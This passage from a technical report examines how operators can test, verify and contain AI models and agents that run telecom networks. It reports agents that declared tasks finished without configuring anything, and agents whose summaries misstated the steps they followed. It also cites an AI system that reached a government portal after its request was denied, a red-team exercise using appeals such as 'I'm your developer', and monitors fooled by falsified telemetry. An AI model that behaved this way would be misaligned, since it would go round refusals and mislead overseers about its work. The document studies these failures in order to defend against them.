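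A proof about a finished model applies to its final parameters, however training produced them, so neither poisoning nor a backdoor trigger can break the proven limit within the stated range of inputs. But interval propagation and exact methods need those parameters, which a vendor may refuse to disclose. Gajjar and colleagues needed only inputs and decisions for their attack, so withholding the parameters can hinder the operator's proof more than the attack.

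### Getting a limit from random noise

Randomised smoothing works without the model's parameters, and for much larger models. Software makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that this answer can't change if an attacker moves the input by less than

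*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

The terms mean:

- *R* is the radius, or the total change the answer can withstand. The total is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value.
- *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise.
- *pA* is the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy, estimated on the low side.
- *pB* is the probability of the second most common answer, estimated on the high side.
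- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

Suppose *σ* is 0.1 and the model outputs "stay awake" on 90% of the noisy copies and "sleep" on the other 10%. Ignoring sampling error, *R* is 0.05 × 2.56, or about 0.128. An attacker could then change a single reading by up to 0.128 without affecting the answer.

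The guarantee is much weaker if the attacker can change every reading. The counter-based xApp has 60 input values, so the same radius covers a change of only about 0.016 to each. The image-based version has 16,384 pixels, so the radius covers a change of about 0.001 per pixel, far less than the changes in the experiments. More noise gives a larger radius only if the model can still recognise the input.

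Smoothing also takes time. In the tests by Chiejina and colleagues, one decision took 2.35 milliseconds with counters and 44 milliseconds with images. Running 1,000 noisy copies one after another would take 2.35 or 44 seconds, too long for an xApp that has to act within a second. Parallel hardware would shorten this, but Gajjar and colleagues deliberately tested only defences that add no delay to a decision. Smoothing is better suited to an rApp that decides every 15 minutes.

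A vote can also limit poisoning, as Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi showed in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). An operator could divide phones into 51 fixed groups, train a separate model on each group's data and let the models vote. A false phone can then corrupt only one model. If 40 models vote to keep a cell awake and 11 vote to let it sleep, an attacker has to change at least 15 votes to reverse the decision, which takes at least 15 false phones. However, each model learns from only about a fiftieth of the data, and the vote doesn't protect against a vendor who tampers with all 51 models.

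### Proving limits for a controller that keeps acting

Because an xApp's decisions affect the data it receives next, limiting each decision may not be enough to limit the total damage. If a model can reduce a cell's transmit power by at most 1 decibel at a time, ten wrong decisions in a row can reduce it by 10 decibels, to a tenth of its original level.

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021), by Tomer Eliyahu, Yafim Kazak, Guy Katz and Michael Schapira, introduced a tool for this problem called whiRL. Engineers give it a learned controller, a description of how the surroundings can respond, and a requirement. The tool searches for a sequence of events that breaks the requirement or tries to prove that none exists within a set number of steps. In tests on controllers for internet congestion, video streaming and job scheduling in computer clusters, whiRL proved some basic requirements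 and found specific situations that violated others.

Each extra step adds another copy of the neural network to the calculation, so ten steps of the small interference xApp would involve 1,120 ReLU neurons instead of 112. At one decision every 10 milliseconds, ten steps cover only a tenth of a second, and an hour would take 360,000 steps.

Induction can remove the limit on the number of steps. Engineers prove that the system starts in a safe state and that every step from a safe state leads to a safe state. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) added this technique in whiRL 2.0 and proved requirements that earlier methods could not. It is hard to find a definition of "safe" that holds from one step to the next. "At least two of these four cells are awake" can work because only commands change it, but "no cell is above 75% load" can't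 because a crowd can arrive whatever the model does.

In *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems* (2024), Pooria Namyar and colleagues searched for inputs that make learned traffic engineering systems perform badly. These systems divide traffic among the links of a large network. The method analyses the learned model together with the software around it, without needing an exact description of every part. The researchers found traffic patterns for which a leading learned system performed far worse than the best possible routing, and far worse than its developers had reported. The worst case is at least that bad and may be worse, because the search does not rule out more damaging patterns.

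More recent research uses proofs during training. *C3* (Chenxi Yang and colleagues, 2024) calculates limits on a congestion controller's behaviour over whole ranges of inputs and rewards versions with better limits. This avoids training a model only to find that nobody can prove anything useful about it. None of these four studies verified an xApp or rApp, so before applying the methods to one, operators would have to build and check a model of how a radio network responds.

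### Choosing what to prove

The most common requirement for a single decision is that it stays the same when the inputs change slightly. This can be the wrong property to prove because, as with stability tests, a model that never changes its answer would pass, and any useful model would fail for some inputs. For example, a model that puts cells to sleep below 20% load must treat loads of 19.9% and 20.1% differently.

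A requirement about the network, such as "never switch off a cell that is above 50% load", is more useful. But the proof can cover only the load reported to the model. If the true load is 70% and an attacker lowers the reading to 40%, the model can switch the cell off without violating the requirement as proved.

Engineers can allow for manipulated readings with a margin. If an attacker can lower a load reading by at most 10 percentage points, engineers should prove that the model never switches off a cell with a reading above 40%. The model will then never switch off a cell whose true load is above 50%, even under attack.

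The proof can't establish the 10-point figure, which depends on how many phones an attacker could control, who can write to the database, and whether other measurements would expose a false measurement. If a configuration mistake lets an attacker write any value, the proof no longer protects anyone, even though it is still mathematically correct.

Hard limits on a model's commands don't depend on any estimate of the attacker's abilities. The power-saving rApp that Gajjar and colleagues attacked had commands only for switching capacity cells on and off. Their attack slowed downloads, but it couldn't make the rApp switch off the coverage cells.

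## How should AI agents that operate networks be assessed?

A language model learns from large amounts of text and can reply with text, including commands for other software. It becomes an AI agent when engineers connect it to tools that read alarms, query routers or change settings, and let it choose which tool to use next. O2 Telefónica's assistant only suggests repairs, but an agent can also carry them out. Operators still need the tests and hard limits they use for other models, but some of the assumptions behind those tests are less reliable for agents.

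### What changes with a language model

An agent that operates a network may receive text such as customer complaints, logs in several vendors' formats and notes from the night shift. Testers can only sample these inputs, because nobody can list every possible sentence. A load forecaster, by contrast, receives a fixed set of numbers, so engineers can state a range for each one.

An agent also works in many steps and reads the result of each command before choosing the next. If it identifies the wrong router as faulty at step three, it may spend the next ten steps trying to repair a healthy device. Testers have to examine the steps as well as the outcome, because an agent could restore a service by switching off the firewall that protects it.

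Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same request can lead to different commands each time. The model may also change, because operators often rent it from a provider that replaces it with newer versions.

Changing even one setting can make a large difference to an agent's performance. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on configuring emulated networks, with and without a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting. The mode helped three of the four models, but it cut DeepSeek V4 Pro's share of fully completed tasks from 85.2% to 73.8%. In some runs, this model sent several commands at once, received an error message and declared the task finished without having configured anything. Operators should therefore treat a change of settings like a model update and repeat their tests.

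### Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian

The RAN Guardian Agent, which Deutsche Telekom built with Google's Gemini models, has been running in Germany since November 2025. It prepares the radio network for Christmas markets, parades and other crowds. Deutsche Telekom describes three agents that work in sequence:

1. One searches online directories and social media for upcoming public events, estimates their size and location, and checks its own findings.
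2. Another compares the expected traffic with the capacity of nearby antennas, monitors the network in real time and recommends measures if the load is high.
3. A third carries out the measures, for example by reallocating network resources or adjusting configurations, and documents its actions and their results.

The first agent reads text that anyone can write, so somebody could announce a festival that doesn't exist. This would do little harm if the system changed settings only in response to measured load, because no crowd would appear to increase the load. It would do more harm if the system moved capacity to the site in advance.

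The company says that the agent takes corrective action autonomously, such as reallocating resources and adjusting configurations. It doesn't list the settings the agent may change, or any that need approval. Tomás (2026) reports in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* that the operator intends to keep human approval for critical changes. To judge how much protection this gives, an outsider would need to know which changes count as critical.

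All the published results come from the company, and no independent check of them appears to be public. *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* (Geelen, 2026) reports that the agent triggered more than 100 corrective actions in its first month and identified 237,000 events for 2026. It also reports that the time to manage a major event fell from hours to around a minute, an improvement of more than 95%. The launch announcement gave a smaller reduction, from roughly an hour to a few minutes.

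The most detailed figures are for the February 2026 Carnival season, when 611 mobile sites served about 130 large events. Only five sites reached peak load, and the agent adjusted those five, so the other 606 provide little evidence about its repairs. Without a comparison, such as with similar sites that the agent left alone, it is unclear whether customers at even those five sites were better off. The company also doesn't report how many events the agent missed or how many of its adjustments made service worse.

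Deutsche Telekom announced in February 2025 that it had tested and verified the agent, which then used the Gemini 2.0 model, but the version that went live used Gemini 2.5. The company may well have repeated its tests, but the earlier results alone wouldn't cover the new version.

A successor called MINDR is meant to diagnose and repair faults across the radio, transport and core networks, and Deutsche Telekom planned the first production releases for later in 2026. A wrong adjustment in the core could affect customers across the country, rather than only the people near a Carnival site.

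### A test programme

An agent that can change a live network needs at least five kinds of test:

| Test | What engineers do | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis on recorded faults | Replay past faults, mixed with periods when nothing was wrong | The agent finds the right cause in the right place, shows its evidence, and reports no fault on a healthy network |
| Repeated runs | Give it the same task many times, in different words | The success rate stays above a minimum set beforehand |
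| False or conflicting telemetry | Make one data source contradict the others | The agent investigates further or hands over to a person |
| Out-of-scope actions | Request forbidden changes, or withdraw a permission halfway through | The agent stops and doesn't look for a way around the refusal |
| Record of actions | Ask an engineer who wasn't present to reconstruct the run | The engineer can find every command, the data behind it and any approval |

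Banks face similar problems with agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before testing and reporting each measure separately, so that excellent diagnosis doesn't obscure repeated attempts to make forbidden changes.

### Can agents find real faults?

*CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026), built from real maintenance cases, is probably the most realistic public test of telecom diagnosis. Most of the researchers work for the equipment maker Huawei. The agents sent diagnostic commands to a system that replayed recorded answers from several vendors' devices. In 126 tasks the agent had to find the causes of a fault, and in 108 it had to reconstruct the route that traffic took.

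| Language model or group | All causes correct | Whole route correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47.6% | 88.0% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 34.9% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25.4% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.5% | 26.9% |
| Human experts | 81.0% | 96.3% |

The experts needed 40 to 60 minutes per task, so an agent could still save time by suggesting causes for an engineer to check. But even the best agent failed to identify the full set of causes in more than half the cases, so its diagnoses are a poor basis for automatic repair.

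The GPT-5.5 agent was better at naming the type of fault than at finding the faulty device. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern across hundreds of simulated incidents, with larger models detecting problems more often but still struggling to locate them. An agent that recognises a disabled port but picks the wrong router may cut off a working link while trying to restore the broken one.

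The GPT-5.5 agent did much worse when information was missing. In 19 of the tasks, the command that would have revealed the fault directly was unavailable, and the agent solved 37% of them. It solved 74% when it was given direct evidence. Operators are most likely to lack such evidence in a serious outage, as Rogers did when its engineers lost remote access to their routers.

In 47 of the 60 cases where this agent found all the causes, it had skipped some of the checks the experts expected. It may have been guessing, or it may have found good evidence in a way the benchmark doesn't recognise, because the benchmark accepts only one set of checks per task. An engineer who has to approve the repair would still want to see the evidence.

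Yan and colleagues ran each agent once per task, and their replayed network couldn't respond to a repair. The scores will also become outdated quickly as models improve. An operator should therefore use the benchmark as a template and build a private version from its own network's faults, which no model could have seen in training.

### Can they change a network safely?

NetConfArena tested configuration changes rather than diagnosis. Its agents had up to 20 turns to inspect a running emulated network, enter commands, check the effect and correct mistakes. The test covered 3,840 runs across 480 tasks. The best agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro without the long reasoning mode, passed 96.1% of the checks in an average task but completed only 85.2% of tasks in full. The lower figure is usually more relevant for a network, because a new configuration that passes nine checks out of ten could still leave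 one town without a route to the emergency answering centre.

Agents may also have done damage while completing some of the tasks. The tests checked for unwanted effects only where the instructions explicitly ruled them out, so an agent could pass despite breaking a connection that the instructions did not mention. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) addresses this with formal verification. After the agent's repair, software compares how the whole network forwards traffic with a specification of how it should. This can expose damage far from the original fault if the specification covers the affected connection.

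Other benchmarks focus on how agents respond to feedback. In *NetArena* (2025), a simulated system returns the new connectivity status after each command, and the agent keeps trying until it solves the problem. *NetAgentBench* (2026) limits time and turns and uses deterministic scoring, so the same actions always receive the same score.

### Why one successful run isn't enough

If an agent succeeds at 95% of tasks, its chance of completing 20 independent tasks without an error is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To have a 95% chance of completing all 20, it would have to succeed about 99.74% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to the steps within one task, unless the agent notices its mistakes and corrects them.

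*ReliabilityBench* (2026) uses this calculation as a baseline and warns that real runs often deviate from it because they aren't independent. Two agents can have the same 95% average for different reasons. One might fail at random on any task, while the other might always succeed on 19 kinds of task and always fail on the twentieth, such as faults involving one vendor's routers. The two agents get about the same score if every task is run once, but running every task 20 times tells them apart. The operator can then keep the second agent away from those routers, but can't avoid the first agent's failures this way because they could occur on any task.

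Network agents' scores vary between runs of the same task. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) ran three agents three times each on 200 troubleshooting scenarios. In 8% of agent-scenario pairs, the score changed between runs by at least half the full range.

Even 20 runs of a scenario without a failure are weak evidence, because they establish with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. A run in FaulT-Bench took around six minutes and cost less than 30 cents, so 300 runs would take 30 hours and cost about $80. That is practical for a dangerous scenario, such as a fault near the equipment that routes emergency calls. Doing the same for 80 scenarios, one run at a time, would take 100 days, so operators have to concentrate on the scenarios where an error would do the most harm.

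### False reports and conflicting data

Most benchmarks assume that something is broken, but people also report faults that don't exist. In 72 of the FaulT-Bench scenarios, the emulated network was healthy and the trouble ticket was wrong. The researchers rewrote these tickets in different styles. The table shows how often each agent reported a fault anyway, as a share of the runs in which it gave an answer. All three agents had the same basic diagnostic tools, and SADE also had troubleshooting playbooks.

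| Ticket | SADE | Claude Code | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, with a suspected cause | 24% | 11% | 16% |
| Vague and apologetic | 32% | 20% | 39% |
| Urgent, with no addresses or device names | 34% | 74% | 45% |

The agents usually disproved the reported symptom but then kept searching until they found a harmless oddity to blame. SADE's playbooks may have made this worse on the technical tickets by giving it more places to look. On the least detailed tickets, Claude Code also ran out of turns without an answer in 49% of its runs.

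When there was a real fault but the ticket named the wrong device, all three agents did well because the symptoms led them to the right one. A test set of only real faults would therefore have missed their main weakness. An agent with permission to make repairs could cause an outage by acting on a mistaken complaint.

Telemetry, the measurements and logs that a network produces about itself, can be false. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that researchers have misled operations agents with manipulated telemetry.

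Engineers can test how an agent handles conflicting data by making sources disagree in an emulated network. For example, the counters of one cell might show no traffic while a test phone in the same cell makes calls normally. The counters are more likely to be broken than the cell, so an agent passes if it asks for another measurement or calls an engineer, and fails if it restarts the cell. The test set also needs cells that really have failed, because otherwise an agent that always calls an engineer would get full marks.

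### Forbidden actions and the record

Tests of out-of-scope actions should include polite requests, urgent requests and tasks that the agent can't finish with its permissions. These tasks matter because an agent may try to get around a refusal. TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* mentions an AI system that accessed an Australian government portal after its initial request was denied.

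Testers should count attempted and blocked actions separately, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends. An agent that attempts 50 forbidden changes and has all 50 blocked does no damage in the test, but one wrongly set permission could let its next attempt through.

An agent's own account of its work isn't a sufficient record. *TelcoAgent-Bench* (Bariah, Mefgouda et al., 2026) tested eight small language models on about 1,470 simulated conversations with a network engineer. The best model followed the exact reference steps in only 30% of cases. Yet all eight wrote final summaries in English that closely resembled the correct ones, scoring 0.82 to 0.89 out of 1 for similarity. An engineer who read only the summaries could easily believe that the agent had followed the procedure.

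The tools, not the agent, should therefore write the log. The log should contain the model version, the instructions, each command with its result, and the name of anyone who gave approval.

### What the TelecomGPT exercise tested

At the 2025 MWC trade show in Barcelona, about 40 people tried to get TelecomGPT, a language model for the telecom industry, to agree with false statements. The organisers included the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, and Khalifa University, which developed the model. *Building Trust in Telecom AI* (Bariah) describes 25 misinformation prompts on subjects such as the date of the first GSM call, the frequencies Wi-Fi 6 uses and whether 5G passes through glass.

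Historical claims made up 20.5% of the participants' successful attacks, false frequencies 19.4%, performance claims 13.3% and appeals to authority 2.5%. The largest group, at 43.5%, was a mixture of other claims.

These percentages don't measure how often the model resisted. They would be the same whether it had failed in 200 of 250 attempts or in 200 of 20,000, and Bariah gives no overall success rate. Appeals to authority account for a small share, but she calls phrases such as "I'm your developer" powerful, so participants may simply have used them less often.

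Bariah argues that false facts can cause harm, for example if an engineer relies on a wrong frequency and misconfigures a live network. This is a fair concern for a model that gives advice. An agent that operates the network can also restart the wrong router, repeat a failed command or ignore a missing permission, even if it knows every frequency. The exercise couldn't reveal these errors because it gave TelecomGPT no network to operate. It also used false statements about settled facts, whereas an agent in an outage has to work out something nobody knows yet.

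The appeals to authority are more relevant to operations. If a model drops its rules for someone who claims to be its developer, an agent built on it might do the same for a trouble ticket sent in the name of the head of operations. To test this, assessors need to request a forbidden action from the agent while its tools are connected in an emulated network.

The GSMA also runs benchmarks that are closer to network operations. TeleLogs tests whether a model can find the cause of problems in 5G data, and TeleYAML tests whether it can turn a request into a precise configuration. A model that AT&T had adapted for telecoms scored highest on TeleLogs. The GSMA says the TeleYAML results show that the industry still has to close the gap between producing fluent language and producing correct configurations.

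### Press on, or ask for proof first?

Most operators that spoke publicly in autumn 2026 wanted to continue using AI agents. Deutsche Telekom is extending its agents from the radio network to the rest of its network. Terje Jensen, a security executive at the Norwegian operator Telenor, told TelecomTV that operators should keep revising their plans as AI models change. Telenor uses advanced models to look for flaws in its software, asks suppliers for early warning of the flaws they find, and is checking whether its recovery plans cover the new risks.

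The large American operators sounded more cautious but did not propose stopping. T-Mobile's technology chief said the company was investing more in monitoring AI and reacting to it. AT&T's technology chief warned that outside software suppliers and AI agents could create security risks that no single operator can solve.

TM Forum, which also validates autonomy levels, most clearly demands that proof come first. Guy Lupo, who leads its work on trustworthy AI, says a network can be at Level 4 and still not be trusted. He wants operators to be able to show where a model came from, what instructions it received, which agent made a change and whether it had permission. In his view, logs aren't enough unless the operator can use them to reconstruct the decision.

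A survey by TM Forum and IBM supports his concern. It found that 72% of participating communications providers believed their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence for it. Providers without such evidence can't demonstrate that their systems are safe, although the systems may be.

In October 2026, TM Forum announced a certification for AI governance, with ten operators as founding members. It covers policy, people, processes and the platform's technical controls, and operators must show that the controls exist and that they work. Accenture, ServiceNow and Amazon Web Services are also involved. All three sell AI services, so they have a commercial interest in customers trusting AI.

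At a TM Forum hackathon the same month, more than 200 developers built controls for a simulated telecom network. The winning team, from Infosys, showed how software could stop an agent that exceeded its limits and refer the decision to a person.

Such controls are necessary, but they don't measure how often an agent makes mistakes within its limits. An operator could have excellent policies, complete logs and a working stop button for an agent that misdiagnoses half the faults it is given. The certification would be a much better guide to an agent's reliability if it also required minimum results in repeated runs, including runs on networks without faults.

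Formal standards are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, a study group at the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, told another group about a new project to write a technical report on evaluating the security of AI agents (ITU, *LS/i on SG17 new work item XSTR.sem-AIA*, 2026).

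## What keeps the network working when a model fails?

Tests and proofs can't rule out every failure, so an operator also has to limit the harm a failing model can do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as letting a model control the system only while the conditions for safe operation hold.

### Limits on permitted actions

A hard limit is a rule in ordinary code that checks every command between the model and the network. The software can reject or replace a command that breaks the rule. *SafeSlice* (2025) describes an application that divides radio capacity between groups of services, with a safety layer that replaces a forbidden allocation with the nearest safe one. But the layer uses a learned model to judge what is safe, so it can also be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. A fixed list of protected cells doesn't have this problem,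 as long as someone keeps the list up to date.

Developers can also train a model to stay within set limits. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), this kind of training typically satisfies the limits only on average, and most reliably once training has settled. That isn't good enough for a hospital's only cell, because a model can meet a limit on average and still break it at times.

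Blocking bad commands can help, but it doesn't guarantee good results either. In a simulation of antenna tilting, *Safe RAN control* (2021) added a filter that blocked commands it judged unsafe. Unsafe states fell from 994 to 639, and the researchers expected a stricter filter to reduce them further.

The time of the check matters too, because a sound decision can become unsound before it takes effect. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes an energy controller that decides to switch off a carrier while traffic is low. Before the command takes effect, another controller predicts a surge. The paper's proposed checking layer would reduce the carrier's power instead, or delay or reject the command. If the carrier were already off, the layer would switch it back on. The proposal is an early design without experimental results, and its checks would have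 to be fast enough for an xApp.

### Monitoring inputs and results

Limits stop only the dangers that engineers foresaw. A monitor checks for other trouble in the model's inputs and in the service customers receive. It has to check the service itself because, as *SoK* (2026) points out, a base station's acknowledgement of a command doesn't show that the service is working.

The ITU approved ITU-T Q.4081, a recommendation on monitoring, in January 2026. CADE's *ITU adopts standard for monitoring AI systems in telecom networks* lists four things operators should monitor under the recommendation. The table applies them to the cell-sleep rApp.

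| What to monitor | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Load readings that are missing, frozen or impossible | False readings that look normal |
| Model performance | Forecast load compared with measured load | Demand that the counters never record |
| Computing resources | A full server that delays decisions | Wrong decisions that arrive on time |
| Drift | Traffic that no longer resembles the training data | A sudden failure between two checks |

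Q.4081 is non-binding guidance. Its official summary, ITU's *Methods and metrics for monitoring machine learning/artificial intelligence in future networks* (2026), gives the main purpose of monitoring as deciding whether a model needs updating. That decision can often wait a day, but a monitor that has to take control away from a model before a cell overloads must act sooner. Following Q.4081 doesn't necessarily give an operator that kind of monitor.

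Every monitor also needs a threshold for raising the alarm. A sensitive one causes false alarms, and an insensitive one misses failures. If a false alarm does harm *F* and a missed failure does harm *M*, the monitor should switch to the fallback when the probability of a real failure exceeds

*F* / (*F* + *M*)

For the cell-sleep rApp, a false alarm wastes some electricity, while a missed failure could block emergency calls. If the operator considers a missed failure 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should act when the probability of failure reaches 0.1%.

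Such a monitor will often raise false alarms. If it checks a model once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, and gives a false alarm in one check out of 10,000, it will raise about 53 a year. If the model takes ten unsafe actions a year and the monitor catches 95% of them, about 85% of all alarms are false. Engineers may start to ignore the alarms, which is a good reason to make the switch to a harmless fallback automatic.

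### The Simplex design

Limits check one command at a time, but the Simplex design can replace the whole controller. The design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), combines a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple one that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them.

Sha uses sorting to explain the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A fast sorting program may contain errors, but checking whether a list is in order is quick. If the fast program returns a wrong list or takes too long, a slower, verified program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct.

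Checking whether a control command is correct is harder, so the decision module instead checks whether the command would keep the system within the range that the simple controller can handle. If it would, the module allows the command, even if a better one exists. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler one based on the older 747. Under the main controller, the aircraft should stay within the range in which the simpler one can fly it safely.

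The switch to the fallback has to happen before the system becomes unsafe. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) separates three regions for a radio network. In the safe region, service is acceptable. The recoverable region contains the states from which the fallback can keep service acceptable. The trigger region lies inside the recoverable region, and the monitor leaves the model in control there. A network can still be working when it is too late for the fallback to keep service acceptable, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to treat the safe and recoverable regions as the same.

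Suppose a cell becomes overloaded at 100% load, and the fallback wakes a second carrier. If the load can rise by 2 percentage points a minute and the carrier needs five minutes to start taking traffic, the load can rise 10 points before the carrier helps. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback at 90% or below. If the monitor's readings can be 15 minutes old, the load can rise 40 points between the reading and the carrier taking traffic, so the threshold drops to 60%. Fresher data would let the operator use the model, and save energy, for more of the day.

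The fallback also needs more control over the network than the model has. If the model can put ten cells to sleep each minute but the fallback can wake only five, the fallback may not catch up.

Finally, a model's failure must not also disable its safeguards. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex works only if the decision module and the simple controller keep running, and an operating-system crash can stop them. An operator can run both on hardware separate from the model's and take control away from the model whenever the monitor stops responding.

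### When Simplex fails in a network

Many machines have an obvious safe state. In the Simplex architecture, the simple controller typically halts the system or performs other basic safe operations, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, Crenshaw (2008) used Simplex for laboratory cars that stop when the software's estimate of their position is too uncertain. Stopping a telecom network isn't safe because it causes an outage.

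Each function therefore needs its own fallback, and each fallback has conditions in which it is a bad choice:

| Function | Possible fallback | When it is a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Putting cells to sleep | Keep every cell awake | During a power cut, when the cells run on batteries |
| Steering traffic | Use the last approved settings | After a link on the old route has failed |
| Blocking spam calls | Let every call through | During a large fraud campaign |

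*Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) uses a similar fallback for a controller based on a language model. If the language model doesn't respond in time, the faster RIC continues with the last validated plan. This works well for a short interruption, but the plan becomes less suitable as the network changes.

Simplex also fails if the monitor reads the same false data as the model. If a broken counter shows 10% load in a full cell, the model may put the neighbouring cell to sleep, and the monitor will not detect the problem. Al-Eryani proved for a simplified network that if an attacker controls enough of the measurements, a safe state and an unsafe one can produce identical measurements. No monitor that reads only those measurements can then catch every unsafe state without also interrupting safe ones.

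Independent measurements help protect the monitor against false measurements from phones. For example, a base station counts how much of its radio capacity is in use, and a phone can't forge that count. Al-Eryani found that with enough of these counters in the right places, the monitor can work even if every measurement from phones is false. But an attacker who can raise the load to the monitor's threshold can still force the network onto its fallback at will.

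The switch can also cause an overload if it wakes or restarts many cells at once. Suppose the network can safely wake 20 cells a minute. A district with 60 sleeping cells would recover in three minutes, but a network with 10,000 would take more than eight hours. The operator can avoid such a long delay by limiting how many cells may sleep at the same time and waking those in the affected area first.

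*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) identifies sudden transitions as a general weakness of Simplex and blends the two controllers' outputs instead. Blending could work for transmit power, which can take intermediate values, but not for a single cell's sleep state, because the cell is either asleep or awake. Returning control to the model also needs care, because the network could switch back and forth repeatedly if the original fault remains.

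### Staged rollout and rollback

Starting with a few sites is as useful for new settings and data files as it is for new models. Cloudflare's November 2025 outage began with a faulty file that went to every machine. The company has since begun releasing most configuration changes gradually, while software checks the network's health and reverses a change that causes trouble. In one system, updates go to non-paying customers first.

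If a new file is unreadable, Cloudflare's software now keeps using the old one. If there is no old one, each service either continues with reduced functions or stops, as engineers decided in advance. This design addresses the cause of the November outage. By Cloudflare's own assessment, a repeat of the fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic.

Work to improve resilience can also create new faults. Cloudflare (2026) traced an outage on 20 February 2026 to a change made under the same programme. The change was meant to automate the manual removal of customers' internet address blocks. Operators therefore need to test and stage changes to their safety software as carefully as changes to their models.

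A new model needs longer rollout stages than a new file. A crash shows up within seconds, but a model that mishandles the evening peak can appear to work well all morning.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version that worked. The operator has to restore the old settings as well as the old model, because cells that the new model put to sleep will otherwise stay asleep. If the model learns during operation, the operator also has to restore the training data from before the fault. Xona Partners advise operators to use automatic rollback and to limit the number of changes in one maintenance window.

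### Access during an outage

Engineers can't switch off a model if its failure also cuts off their access to the equipment. Since its 2022 outage, Rogers has built a physically separate management network and added backup connections from other providers. Rogers says in a filing in CRTC's *General Information* that it had carried out all of Xona Partners' recommendations by July 2025.

Login problems can hinder repairs as much as a lost connection. Cloudflare protects its systems with its own security products, so an outage could lock its engineers out. Previously, only a handful of people could use the emergency route, and it gave them few tools. The company has since built backup routes for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April 2026.

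AI adds another dependency. If an operator uses a language model in an outside data centre to diagnose faults, a core network failure may cut off access to the model. Engineers need to be able to use the off switch, read the logs and enter commands without the model.

### A downtime budget

Availability of 99.999% allows 5.26 minutes of downtime a year. Suppose a model takes ten unsafe actions a year, each of which interrupts service. The protections catch 95% of them and restore service in 2 minutes, and the rest last 60 minutes. The expected downtime is

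10 × (0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 60) = 49 minutes

This is more than nine times the budget, although the protections catch almost everything. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

| Improvement | Minutes from caught actions | Minutes from missed actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 30 | 49 |
| Restore service after caught actions in 1 minute | 9.5 | 30 | 39.5 |
| Catch 97.5% | 19.5 | 15 | 34.5 |
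| End missed failures after 30 minutes | 19 | 15 | 34 |
| Halve the number of unsafe actions | 9.5 | 15 | 24.5 |
| Prevent nine out of ten unsafe actions | 1.9 | 3 | 4.9 |

Preventing unsafe actions helps most because it reduces both kinds of downtime. Even a monitor that caught every unsafe action would leave 20 minutes of downtime. Hard limits should therefore come first, if engineers can describe the dangerous commands well enough to block them.

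The last row only just meets the target, and only on average. With one unsafe action a year, most years would have 2 minutes of downtime, but about one year in twenty would have an hour. The operator also needs part of the 5.26 minutes for power cuts, broken cables and other faults unrelated to AI.

False alarms also use up the budget. If each of the 53 false alarms in the earlier example interrupts service for 10 seconds, they add almost 9 minutes a year. Waiting for a second bad reading would prevent most of them if the errors were independent. But with one reading a minute, it would also delay the response to each real failure by a minute, adding about 9.5 minutes. In this example, the operator would do better to make the switch less disruptive.

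Staged rollout isn't in the table because it reduces how many people a failure affects, not how long it lasts. If every unsafe action reached only 5% of users, the average user would lose about 2.5 minutes of service a year instead of 49, but people in an affected district would still lose service for up to an hour.

### Testing the fallback by causing faults

The figures of 95% and 2 minutes are only guesses until the operator tests them. In fault injection, engineers cause a fault deliberately and watch how the protections respond. For the cell-sleep rApp, they could try the following:

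| Injected fault | Expected response |
|---|---|
| Freeze a district's load counters | The monitor notices, and sleeping cells wake in batches |
| Order a protected cell to sleep | The hard limit blocks the command and reports it |
| Stop the monitor | The model loses control, and the fallback takes over |
| Cut the link between the RIC and a base station | The base station keeps its cells awake by itself |
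| Shut down a test core while its base stations stay on | Phones make emergency calls through another operator |

The last test recreates the situation in the Rogers outage, and Xona Partners recommend that Rogers include it when testing emergency roaming.

Engineers should record four results for each fault:

- **Time to detect:** how long the fault lasts before the monitor raises an alarm.
- **Time to restore:** how long it takes until customers have normal service again, not just until the software reverses the command.
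- **Service kept:** the share of normal traffic that the network carries in the meantime.
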